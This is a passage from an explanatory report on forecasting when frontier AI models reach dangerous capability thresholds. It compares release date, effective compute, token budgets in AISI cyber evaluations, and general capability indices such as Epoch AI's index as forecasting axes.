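| Sixfold increase | 9.8 months | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

A trigger based on effective compute, unlike a fixed schedule, makes tests more frequent when progress speeds up. But the company has to know its own rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose its training compute grows fivefold a year and it tests whenever it estimates that effective compute has quadrupled. If it assumes algorithmic progress of 3× a year when the true rate is 6×, it will test every 6.1 months, and effective compute will grow 5.7-fold between tests. Setting a maximum time between tests guards against this kind of error.

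Both companies have since revised their policies. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, the company must publish a discussion of how its risk analysis changes when a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in its previous risk report, according to the summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*. That wording leaves more to judgement than a fourfold increase does. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 adds "tracked capability levels", which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

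Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still uses effective compute to describe the pace of progress. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and one way to meet it involves doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take less than four months.

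## Post-training and inference compute that the training figure leaves out

Forecasters who plot capability against training compute usually leave out most post-training compute and all inference compute. Both raise the scores that forecasters fit their trend lines to, and researchers have begun to measure by how much.

### A persuasion experiment with identical post-training

Researchers can isolate the effect of training compute by giving models of many sizes the same post-training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, then talked for an average of nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them toward one side. They then rated the statement again, and the researchers compared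 their answers with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

The 17 base models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, with about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP of pre-training, to Grok-3, with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶. Hackenburg and colleagues call their axis "effective compute", but for the open models the figure is about 6 · N · D, with no adjustment for better methods. They gave most of the open models the same post-training, based on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The other models kept their developers' post-training.

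| Models in the fit | Gain in persuasion per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Among models given identical post-training, persuasiveness rose steadily with compute, and a flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line. Persuasiveness did not reliably rise with compute among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

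Differences in post-training between models can hide the effect of compute because outsiders cannot observe them. If companies put less effort into post-training their largest models, those models score lower than their compute would suggest and the fitted line is too flat. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved participants by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both probably much larger models. Errors in the compute figures may also have flattened the line. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, whereas Epoch AI estimates three times.

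The experiments also included an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the same estimated pre-training compute as the March 2025 version. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. On the line fitted to all the models, a gain of that size takes about 160 times as much compute, or more than three years of growth if training runs grow fivefold a year. OpenAI achieved it in under eight months, apparently by changing only the post-training.

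Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a reward model, which predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion, on more than 56,000 conversations. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it rated highest. This raised the persuasiveness of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B by 2.3 points on average, a larger gain than a tenfold increase in compute would have given. The 8B model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which had an estimated 50 times its pre-training compute.

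Models that companies had already post-trained gained only 0.6 points from the reward model, so a forecaster cannot correct for post-training by adding a fixed bonus to every score. The method also uses more inference compute, because the model writes 12 replies for each one it sends.

It is also unclear in advance which kind of post-training will work. Hackenburg and colleagues got no significant gain from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, in this case successful conversations. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did get one in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, a trial in which 835 Americans read written arguments. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive texts increased its persuasive effect by 0.3 standard deviations. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments,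 added almost nothing. GPT-4, a far larger model, changed readers' opinions no more than neutral texts did.

Post-training may improve persuasion more than it improves other skills. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and a developer can get a model to make more claims without training a larger one. Improving a model's ability to find flaws in software may take more compute.

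### The growing share of reinforcement learning

Forecasters could add post-training compute to the pre-training figure where they know it, but the total would have barely reflected the early growth of reinforcement learning, which started from a small base. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models.

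The share has grown since, though developers rarely disclose it. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding tool company Cursor said that reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 used more compute than pre-training the base model. This is a second-hand report from a marketing blog, and it concerns one company that builds on an existing base model.

The trend changes as post-training takes a growing share of compute. Suppose a developer keeps pre-training at 100 units of compute and increases reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 1,000, and each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the model's score. The score then rises by three equal steps while pre-training compute stays the same.

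| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total, in orders of magnitude | Time needed if the total grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – | – |
| 10 | 110 | 0.04 | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 200 | 0.26 | 4.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.74 | 13 months |

The score rises by the same amount at each step, but the last step takes 20 times as many orders of magnitude of total compute as the first. The curve of score against total compute is therefore almost vertical at first and then flattens. The curve against release date flattens too, because the developer can make the first hundredfold increase within half a year but needs 13 months for the next tenfold increase. A forecaster who fits a line to the early, steep part of either curve and extends it will predict a crossing date that is too early.

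*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, applies this argument to METR's fast trend since 2024. It forecasts that the trend will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending.

The slowdown could be milder than in the table. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a better reinforcement learning method more than doubled the gain from extra compute. Epoch AI thinks developers have probably made considerable progress of this kind since the first reasoning models, when reinforcement learning was such a small part of the training cost that they had little reason to make it efficient.

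The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may also depend on the total budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where they could do many training runs. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

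Pre-training loss still predicted a model's puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models pre-trained on more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. These models are tiny by today's standards. If the result holds at the frontier, pre-training compute remains a useful predictor, but it leaves out a larger part of training as the budget grows.

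Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning appears only when the model also uses more inference compute. In the example Ord analyses, the training enabled a model to make productive use of reasoning about 30 times as long, and the longer reasoning raised the score much more than the training alone did. According to Epoch AI, Ord compared the two using OpenAI's charts for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from 33% to 66%. Matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

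Epoch AI doubts the 10,000 figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts have few points. But it agrees that when a model can solve a task with more inference compute, adding inference is often more efficient than adding reinforcement learning.

### How success rises with the token budget

Evaluators limit inference compute by setting a token budget for each attempt at a task. AISI usually allows 2.5 million tokens, but in March 2026 its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests with up to 50 million. The security firm Irregular ran similar tests on its own tasks, with up to 1,000 turns per attempt. Models can only process a limited amount of text at once, so AISI gave them a tool that condenses the earlier part of an attempt.

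Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate held, the model would need about 650 million tokens to succeed half the time.

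AISI's *More compute, more capability* attributes the steady rise to differences between tasks. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. This minimum scaled with human completion time to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents complete another group of longer tasks.

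AISI has not yet published the full analysis, and one of its examples fits the formula badly. It says a week of human work takes billions of tokens. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so with a power of at most 1.0 it should take at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour-long task. For the week to take even a billion tokens, the hour-long task would have to take at least 25 million.

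Repeated attempts alone would also produce a logarithmic curve. Suppose one agent submits the best of ten independent attempts and another submits its only attempt. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first agent wins with odds of ten to one. On the Elo scale, that is a gap of 400 points, and every further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared this baseline with four agent systems on four benchmarks, at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. At small budgets, several systems gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase. At larger budgets, extra tokens still improved results, but the systems gained no more per tenfold increase than independent retries did. If this holds more widely, a forecaster extending a curve to an untested budget can expect logarithmic growth at best.

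### Tasks that benefit and tasks that do not

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond hacking. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added results from two sets of AISI cyber tests for an overlapping group of models. The models could revise and resubmit their answers, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens an attempt had used when it first succeeded and counted it as a success at every larger budget, so one long attempt gave a result for every budget below its cap.

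| Benchmark | Budget that evaluators typically use | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
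| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains are uncertain because they varied widely between models and the FrontierMath subset contained only 12 tasks. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators' budgets were already generous. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

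On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the software told models whether they were right and 8.3 when it didn't. An attacker gets this kind of feedback automatically, because an exploit either works or fails. A model that guides a novice through laboratory work gets much less. A small token budget may therefore distort forecasts of cyber capability more than forecasts of biological capability, although HealthBench is only a rough guide to biological capability.

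All ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, though by a lenient test that required a gain of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. In The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it could get no further and Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps.

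Newer models made better use of large budgets. On most of the benchmarks, they solved more tasks at least twice in five attempts, and solved those tasks more consistently. The number of tokens used per solved task fell less regularly. According to AISI, newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

How an evaluator uses the token budget also affects the score. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but the score on FrontierMath rose only from 63% to 65%. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, and some did better with one long attempt. An evaluation report that gives only the total token count therefore omits part of what determined the result.

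### How the budget changes the slope

Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so increasing the budget makes the trend line steeper as well as higher. In an example from AISI, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised a recent frontier model's 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the current frontier, the same increase raises the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

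The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubles every 67 to 91 days with a token budget of 2.5 million and every 40 to 50 days with 50 million. Both doubling times are much shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which covered a longer period and used the smaller budget.

The 60% figure seems to depend heavily on the older models in the fit. Between the model with the 40-minute horizon and the current frontier, the horizon grew threefold at the smaller budget (from 40 minutes to 2 hours) and 3.5-fold at the larger one (from 4 hours to 14). Based on those two models alone, the larger budget would make the trend only about 14% steeper. The horizons are rounded, and the earlier model may not lie exactly on the frontier line, but the extra steepness still seems less certain than the current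 frontier's jump from 2 to 14 hours with the larger budget.

The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's success on all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, also within 2.5 million tokens. The discrepancy may come from how AISI calculated the horizons. To compare budgets, it fitted them to "token-censored success rates", which probably means that it ran long attempts and counted those that had not succeeded by 2.5 million tokens as failures at that budget. An agent given 50 million tokens may use them less efficiently than one that has to finish within 2.5 million. If so, the method understates horizons at the smaller budget and overstates the effect of raising it.

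### A 40-hour threshold at two budgets

Suppose a forecaster treats an 80% horizon of 40 hours, one working week, as the threshold for dangerous cyber capability. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best model has a 2-hour horizon, which must grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings. With 50 million tokens, it has a 14-hour horizon, which must grow less than threefold, or 1.5 doublings. The table below gives the time to reach 40 hours at each budget, along with two mixed cases that separate the effect of the starting horizon from the effect of the slope.

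| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | 67–91 days (2.5 million tokens) | 290–390 days |
| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 67–91 days (2.5 million tokens) | 100–140 days |
| 2 hours (2.5 million tokens) | 40–50 days (50 million tokens) | 170–220 days |
| 14 hours (50 million tokens) | 40–50 days (50 million tokens) | 61–76 days |

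For the same models and tasks, the crossing is about ten to thirteen months away at the small budget and two to two and a half months away at the large one. Most of the difference comes from the starting horizon, which is seven times longer at the large budget. In the first section's example, the doubling time mattered more, but there the error in the starting horizon was only a factor of two. The forecast at the large budget also depends less on the 60% figure being right, since the 14-hour horizon alone brings the crossing forward by six months or more.

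Neither forecast should be taken as a date for a real attack. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is already an extrapolation, and the 40-hour threshold is more than three times as long as that task.

The larger budget may also become too small before the horizon reaches 40 hours. AISI estimates that The Last Ones takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the tokens needed scale with human time raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0, a similar 40-hour task would need about 49 to 60 million. An agent with 50 million tokens would run out of tokens on many such tasks, and the measured horizon would start to level off even if models kept improving. This estimate relies on a single task, but it suggests that evaluators will need a larger budget as well as longer tasks to confirm a 40-hour crossing.

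### The effect on both axes

A small, fixed token budget holds back the newest models most, so a trend over release dates is too shallow and its crossing date too late. If evaluators raise the budget partway through the series, the trend includes progress that came from the larger budget. Raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens a 2-hour horizon to 14 hours without any new model. At the doubling time measured with the small budget, that increase equals six to eight months of progress.

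Switching to training compute does not remove the problem, because a model's position on that axis does not depend on how many tokens it uses. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer can cut training compute by a factor of ten by using about 25 times as much inference compute. At that rate, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million is equivalent to using about 8.5 times as much training compute, or 16 months of growth at fivefold a year. A forecaster who combines scores from two evaluators with different token budgets could make an error of that size.

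The amount of inference compute needed to match a given increase in training compute differs between tasks, and extra tokens eventually stop helping, so inference cannot replace training indefinitely. MIRI also finds that models trained with more compute score higher at any inference budget, and that larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks. A small inference budget therefore limits the scores of the models with the most training compute, which flattens the capability trend against both training compute and release date.

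### Whether a fixed budget keeps models comparable

AISI has good reasons for its 2.5-million-token cap. The cap gives every model the same budget, so differences in the results come from the models. It also keeps the horizon measurable, because without it the best models complete too many tasks for AISI to calculate one. And it saves money, since an evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. An evaluator who only wants to know whether this year's models are better than last year's can get a useful answer with this cap.

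But newer models can do more work with the same number of tokens. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Part of the trend at a fixed token budget therefore comes from models using tokens more efficiently, which matters less to an attacker who can afford more of them.

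The cap of 2.5 million tokens is also far below what an attacker could afford. AISI's average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. A forecast based on the lower cap assumes that someone attempting a serious cyberattack would stop after spending a few dollars.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets, over a wide range of budgets. This keeps the models comparable and gives the forecaster a separate trend line for each budget, much as Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The forecaster can then use the line that fits the attacker's budget, whether the attacker is a well-funded group or someone with little money.

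A limit in dollars may describe attackers better than a limit in tokens. AISI and Irregular calculate the cost per success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. This cost is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong failed attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) similarly argues that, for security teams, performance at a cost limit is a better guide to an agent's practical value than peak capability.

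If the limit is set in dollars, the crossing date depends on the attacker's budget. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous task first becomes possible at $50,000 per success. A group that can pay only $500 would have to wait for a 100-fold fall in cost, which takes two years at the faster rate and almost three at the slower one. The wait would be longer if the fall slows, which Epoch AI warns may happen because a model can probably shrink only so far before it loses its general skills, and because the cheaper models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

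## Model rank and general capability scores as the axis

Forecasters can also place each model by how it compares with other models. People often call this a model's rank, but the word can mean three things:

- Release order counts every model as it comes out, so the tenth model released sits at 10.
- Record order counts only the models that beat every earlier model on some score, so the tenth record-setter sits at 10.
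- A general capability score places a model by its results across many tests or comparisons. Sorting models by this score gives an order, and the score also shows how far apart they are.

### What a count of models loses

Release order is the least useful of these axes. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day in August 2025, and they score 150, 146 and 141 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecaster would have to order them arbitrarily, and could make that launch look like a rise or a fall in ability.

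Record order leaves out models that don't beat the previous best score, but it counts every new record as one step, however small the gain. Suppose the best score rises by 14 points a year for two years, and developers release models more often in the second year.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the best score | 14 points | 14 points |
| Record-setting models | 4 | 8 |
| Gain per record | 3.5 points | 1.75 points |

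Progress is a straight line when plotted against dates, but it seems to slow to half its pace when plotted against record order, only because the release schedule has changed.

The forecast crossing date is also wrong. Suppose the dangerous level is 28 points above the best model at the end of the second year, which is two years away at the steady pace. A forecaster who averages over all 12 records gets 2.3 points per record and concludes that developers need 12 more records. At the latest pace of eight a year, those would take 18 months, so the forecast date is six months too early.

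GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3 Opus then became the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. On an axis of record order, GPT-4's year in the lead takes the same single step as any later lead. The score gains between leaders also vary. OpenAI's o1 beat o1-mini, the previous leader, by 6.2 points, while GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.5.

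Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even when it is well within the uncertainty of the scores. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, behind GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3. The 90% interval for each model spans about 11 points. If a small revision put Claude Fable 5 ahead, the number of leaders would rise by one and every later record-setter would move one place along the axis.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much developers control this axis. In it, every other company gives up and Anthropic has a much stronger model ready for release on 1 January 2027. The record count rises by one if Anthropic releases nothing before then, but by about 100 if it first releases 100 small upgrades that lead up to the same model. The best model available on that date is the same in both cases.

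### The frontier depends on the axis

Pimpale and colleagues count a model as on the frontier if no model released earlier (or trained with less compute, when compute is the axis) scored higher.

A model can therefore be on one frontier but not the other. The table applies the definition to four models in Epoch AI's data. The compute frontier includes only models with a compute estimate.

| Model | Release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | On the date frontier | On the compute frontier |
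|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 | No | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 set no record when it came out, because GPT-5 had scored higher almost six months earlier. But it came within two points of GPT-5 with about a tenth of the estimated training compute, and no model with less compute had scored higher. Grok 4 is on neither the release-date frontier nor the compute frontier, because OpenAI's o3-pro led the index when Grok 4 came out, and GPT-5 scored higher with less compute.

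A new release can remove an older model from the compute frontier, but never from the date frontier. GPT-4 is off the compute frontier because later models, including Kimi K2.5, scored much higher with less compute. GPT-5 may not belong there either. Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.4, but Epoch AI has no compute figure for it. If Moonshot trained it with less than 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which seems likely given the figure for Kimi K2.5, GPT-5 drops off the frontier. Epoch AI also labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 "Speculative."

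A fit of scores against compute can be badly wrong if it uses the models on the date frontier instead of those on the compute frontier. The line through GPT-4 and GPT-5, the two models on the date frontier, rises by 24 points over half an order of magnitude of compute, so it puts a threshold 10 points above GPT-5 at only 1.6 times GPT-5's compute. The line through Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, the two models on the compute frontier, rises by 1.6 points over slightly more than one order of magnitude, so it puts the same threshold at about three million times GPT-5's compute.

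Neither figure is believable. The line through GPT-4 and GPT-5 counts more than two years of better methods as an effect of compute. The other line compares a large model with a newer one built with better methods, which hides most of the effect of compute. The forecaster has to choose the frontier that matches the axis and also correct for progress in methods.

### Elo ratings and PC-1

Elo ratings come from chess. For language models, the contests are users' choices between two models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. A rating system finds the numbers that best explain these votes, using the formula

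P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

where S_A and S_B are the two ratings. Only the difference matters. A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests, wherever the two are on the scale.

Elo has no ceiling, because a stronger model can always win more often. But a rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of models that produced it. Pimpale and colleagues therefore treat their forecasts as conditional, estimating how good a model would be if it had a given rating relative to today's models. The pool will have changed by the time such a model exists. Winning odds are also a poor measure of how much better a model is at real work. Lewis points out that a model that beats another at a coding contest 99.9% of the time isn't necessarily a thousand times better at coding. In addition, few Chatbot Arena users are judging whether a model can attack a computer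 network.

PC-1, short for first principal component, uses benchmark scores instead of votes. Researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then look for the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible when each model's scores are combined into one number:

PC-1 = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ to sₙ are the model's benchmark scores and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that this one number captured about 80% of the variation in the table. They used the three best combinations in their predictions, while Pimpale and colleagues used only the first.

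PC-1 is measured in points of accuracy on one particular mix of benchmarks, so its values do not carry over to a different mix. It also saturates. If the best model already averages 90% on all the benchmarks, later models can raise that average by at most 10 points, however much more capable they are.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so none of them can follow progress for long. The index joins more than 50 of them into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

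expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its index score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three at once from the full set of results. It can therefore compare two models tested on different benchmarks through other models tested on both.

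α determines how finely a benchmark can separate models. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so an increase in capability from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI fits the index to benchmark results alone, without dates or compute, so the method does not force the index to rise steadily over time.

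Epoch AI set the zero and the size of a point by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every 4.3 months.

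The index has no maximum, but old scores can change because each new result affects the whole fit. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can target benchmarks in training, which would make some models look more capable than they are.

Lewis objects that treating equal gains in points as equal gains in capability assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, apart from its position and steepness. If the shape of the curve can differ between benchmarks, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Most of the overall picture still holds without the assumption, since index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, but a change in the pace of progress is much harder to establish.

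Lewis applies this to the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024. Benchmarks released since 2024 mostly test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. Reasoning models may have gained points partly because the tests had shifted towards their strengths. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, showed no acceleration. That fits his account, but it fits Epoch AI's suggestion that developers had not trained for that setting equally well. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive.

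### From date to general score to dangerous capability

A general score says little about danger until someone connects it to a dangerous skill. Two-step forecasts, like the Cybench forecast based on Elo ratings, do this with two fitted curves:

z = c · t + d

y = σ(e · z + f)

The straight line gives the best general score z at date t. The S-curve gives the pass rate y of a model with that score on a test of the dangerous skill. The constants c, d, e and f are fitted.

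Suppose the best general score is 160 today and rises by 14 points a year. On a hacking test, models with a general score of 165 succeed half the time, and the slope e is 0.2. A pass rate of 90% then requires a general score of 165 + 2.2 / 0.2, or 176. That is 16 points above today's best, so the best score would reach it in just under 14 months.

Substituting the line into the S-curve gives y = σ(e · c · t + e · d + f), which is another S-curve over dates. A one-step forecast that fits the pass rate directly against release date has the same shape, so the two-step method can improve on it only through the data it uses.

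The two-step fit has more data. Its straight line can use every frontier model with a general score, including models that nobody gave the hacking test. For the S-curve, Pimpale and colleagues used every model that had taken the test, whether or not it was on the frontier, because they expected general ability to relate to test score in the same way for both groups. A one-step fit has only the few models that set a record on the hacking test in the short time before it saturates.

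The first step should also be smoother, because jumps on single tests tend to cancel out in a general score. Ho and colleagues found that their general score, the basis of Epoch AI's index, predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Some benchmarks did better, but on many fewer models.

Distortions in the general scale don't necessarily change the forecast. If Lewis is right and recent benchmarks have stretched the upper part of the index, the best score rises too fast, but the models used to fit the S-curve also appear further apart. The threshold therefore moves away by the same factor, and the crossing date doesn't change. As with the multiplier for effective compute, this works only if the past data and the threshold lie on the same part of the scale.

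Ho and colleagues used the two steps to forecast time horizons. They extended the trend in their general score to October 2028 and converted the result to a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. An interval that wide is normal for a three-year forecast, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the relation between general score and horizon will change far beyond the tested range.

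### When a dangerous skill leaves the trend

The weak point of this method is that a general score can summarise most models well and still misjudge a model with an unusually strong dangerous skill. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on software engineering than its general score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test of reading images. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may have a low index score even if it is very capable in its field. A model trained mainly to attack software could therefore cross a cyber threshold long before its general score would predict.

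Epoch AI also has a separate index for cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 and made a new joint fit. A cyber score of 160 means that a model does as well on cyber tests as expected from a model with a general score of 160.

Epoch AI scales the cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so it cannot show whether hacking skill improves faster than general ability over the long run. It can still show one-off jumps, when a model moves well above the line.

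Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

Unlike its cyber score, GPT-5.5's general score was close to its trend. If the general trend rose 14 points a year from GPT-5, it had reached about 160 by GPT-5.5's release in April 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 158.6 and its more expensive Pro version scored 161.3. A forecaster who knew these scores in advance would still have predicted too little cyber skill, although a three-month lead is small compared with the uncertainty in either index.

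In the example above, the hacking test reaches 90% in just under 14 months. If the next model made a jump like Mythos Preview's, scoring seven months ahead of the trend in hacking but on trend in general ability, the test would reach 90% in about seven months.

The jump was also easy to miss at first. Many of the tests used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked alike. Epoch AI could measure the gap only after researchers had released harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A two-step forecast has the same problem if the forecaster fits its S-curve to a nearly saturated test, because the curve then cannot show that one model is far more dangerous than the rest.

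Groups of models can also depart from the general relation. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the general index since January 2026. On the cyber index, the lag in October was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months from its own cyber tests of an earlier open model.

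The general and cyber lags may differ less than they appear to, because the average gap in general scores was eight points, or about seven months at 14 points a year. But if open models do have less cyber skill than closed models with the same general score, an S-curve fitted mostly to open models gives too late a date for the first closed model to cross a cyber threshold.

A forecaster can correct for a known gap between a developer's cyber and general scores. If the developer's models score five points higher on the cyber index, its next model needs a general score of 171 instead of 176 to reach the example's threshold, and crosses it about four months sooner. Estimating the gap requires cyber results from the developer's recent models, and a gap measured on GPT-5.5 would not have predicted Mythos Preview's cyber performance.

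## Which axis has predicted better

Newer frontier models have mostly used more training compute than older ones. Because of this collinearity, a forecaster who fits scores against both release date and training compute can get a close fit and still not know how much of the progress to credit to each.

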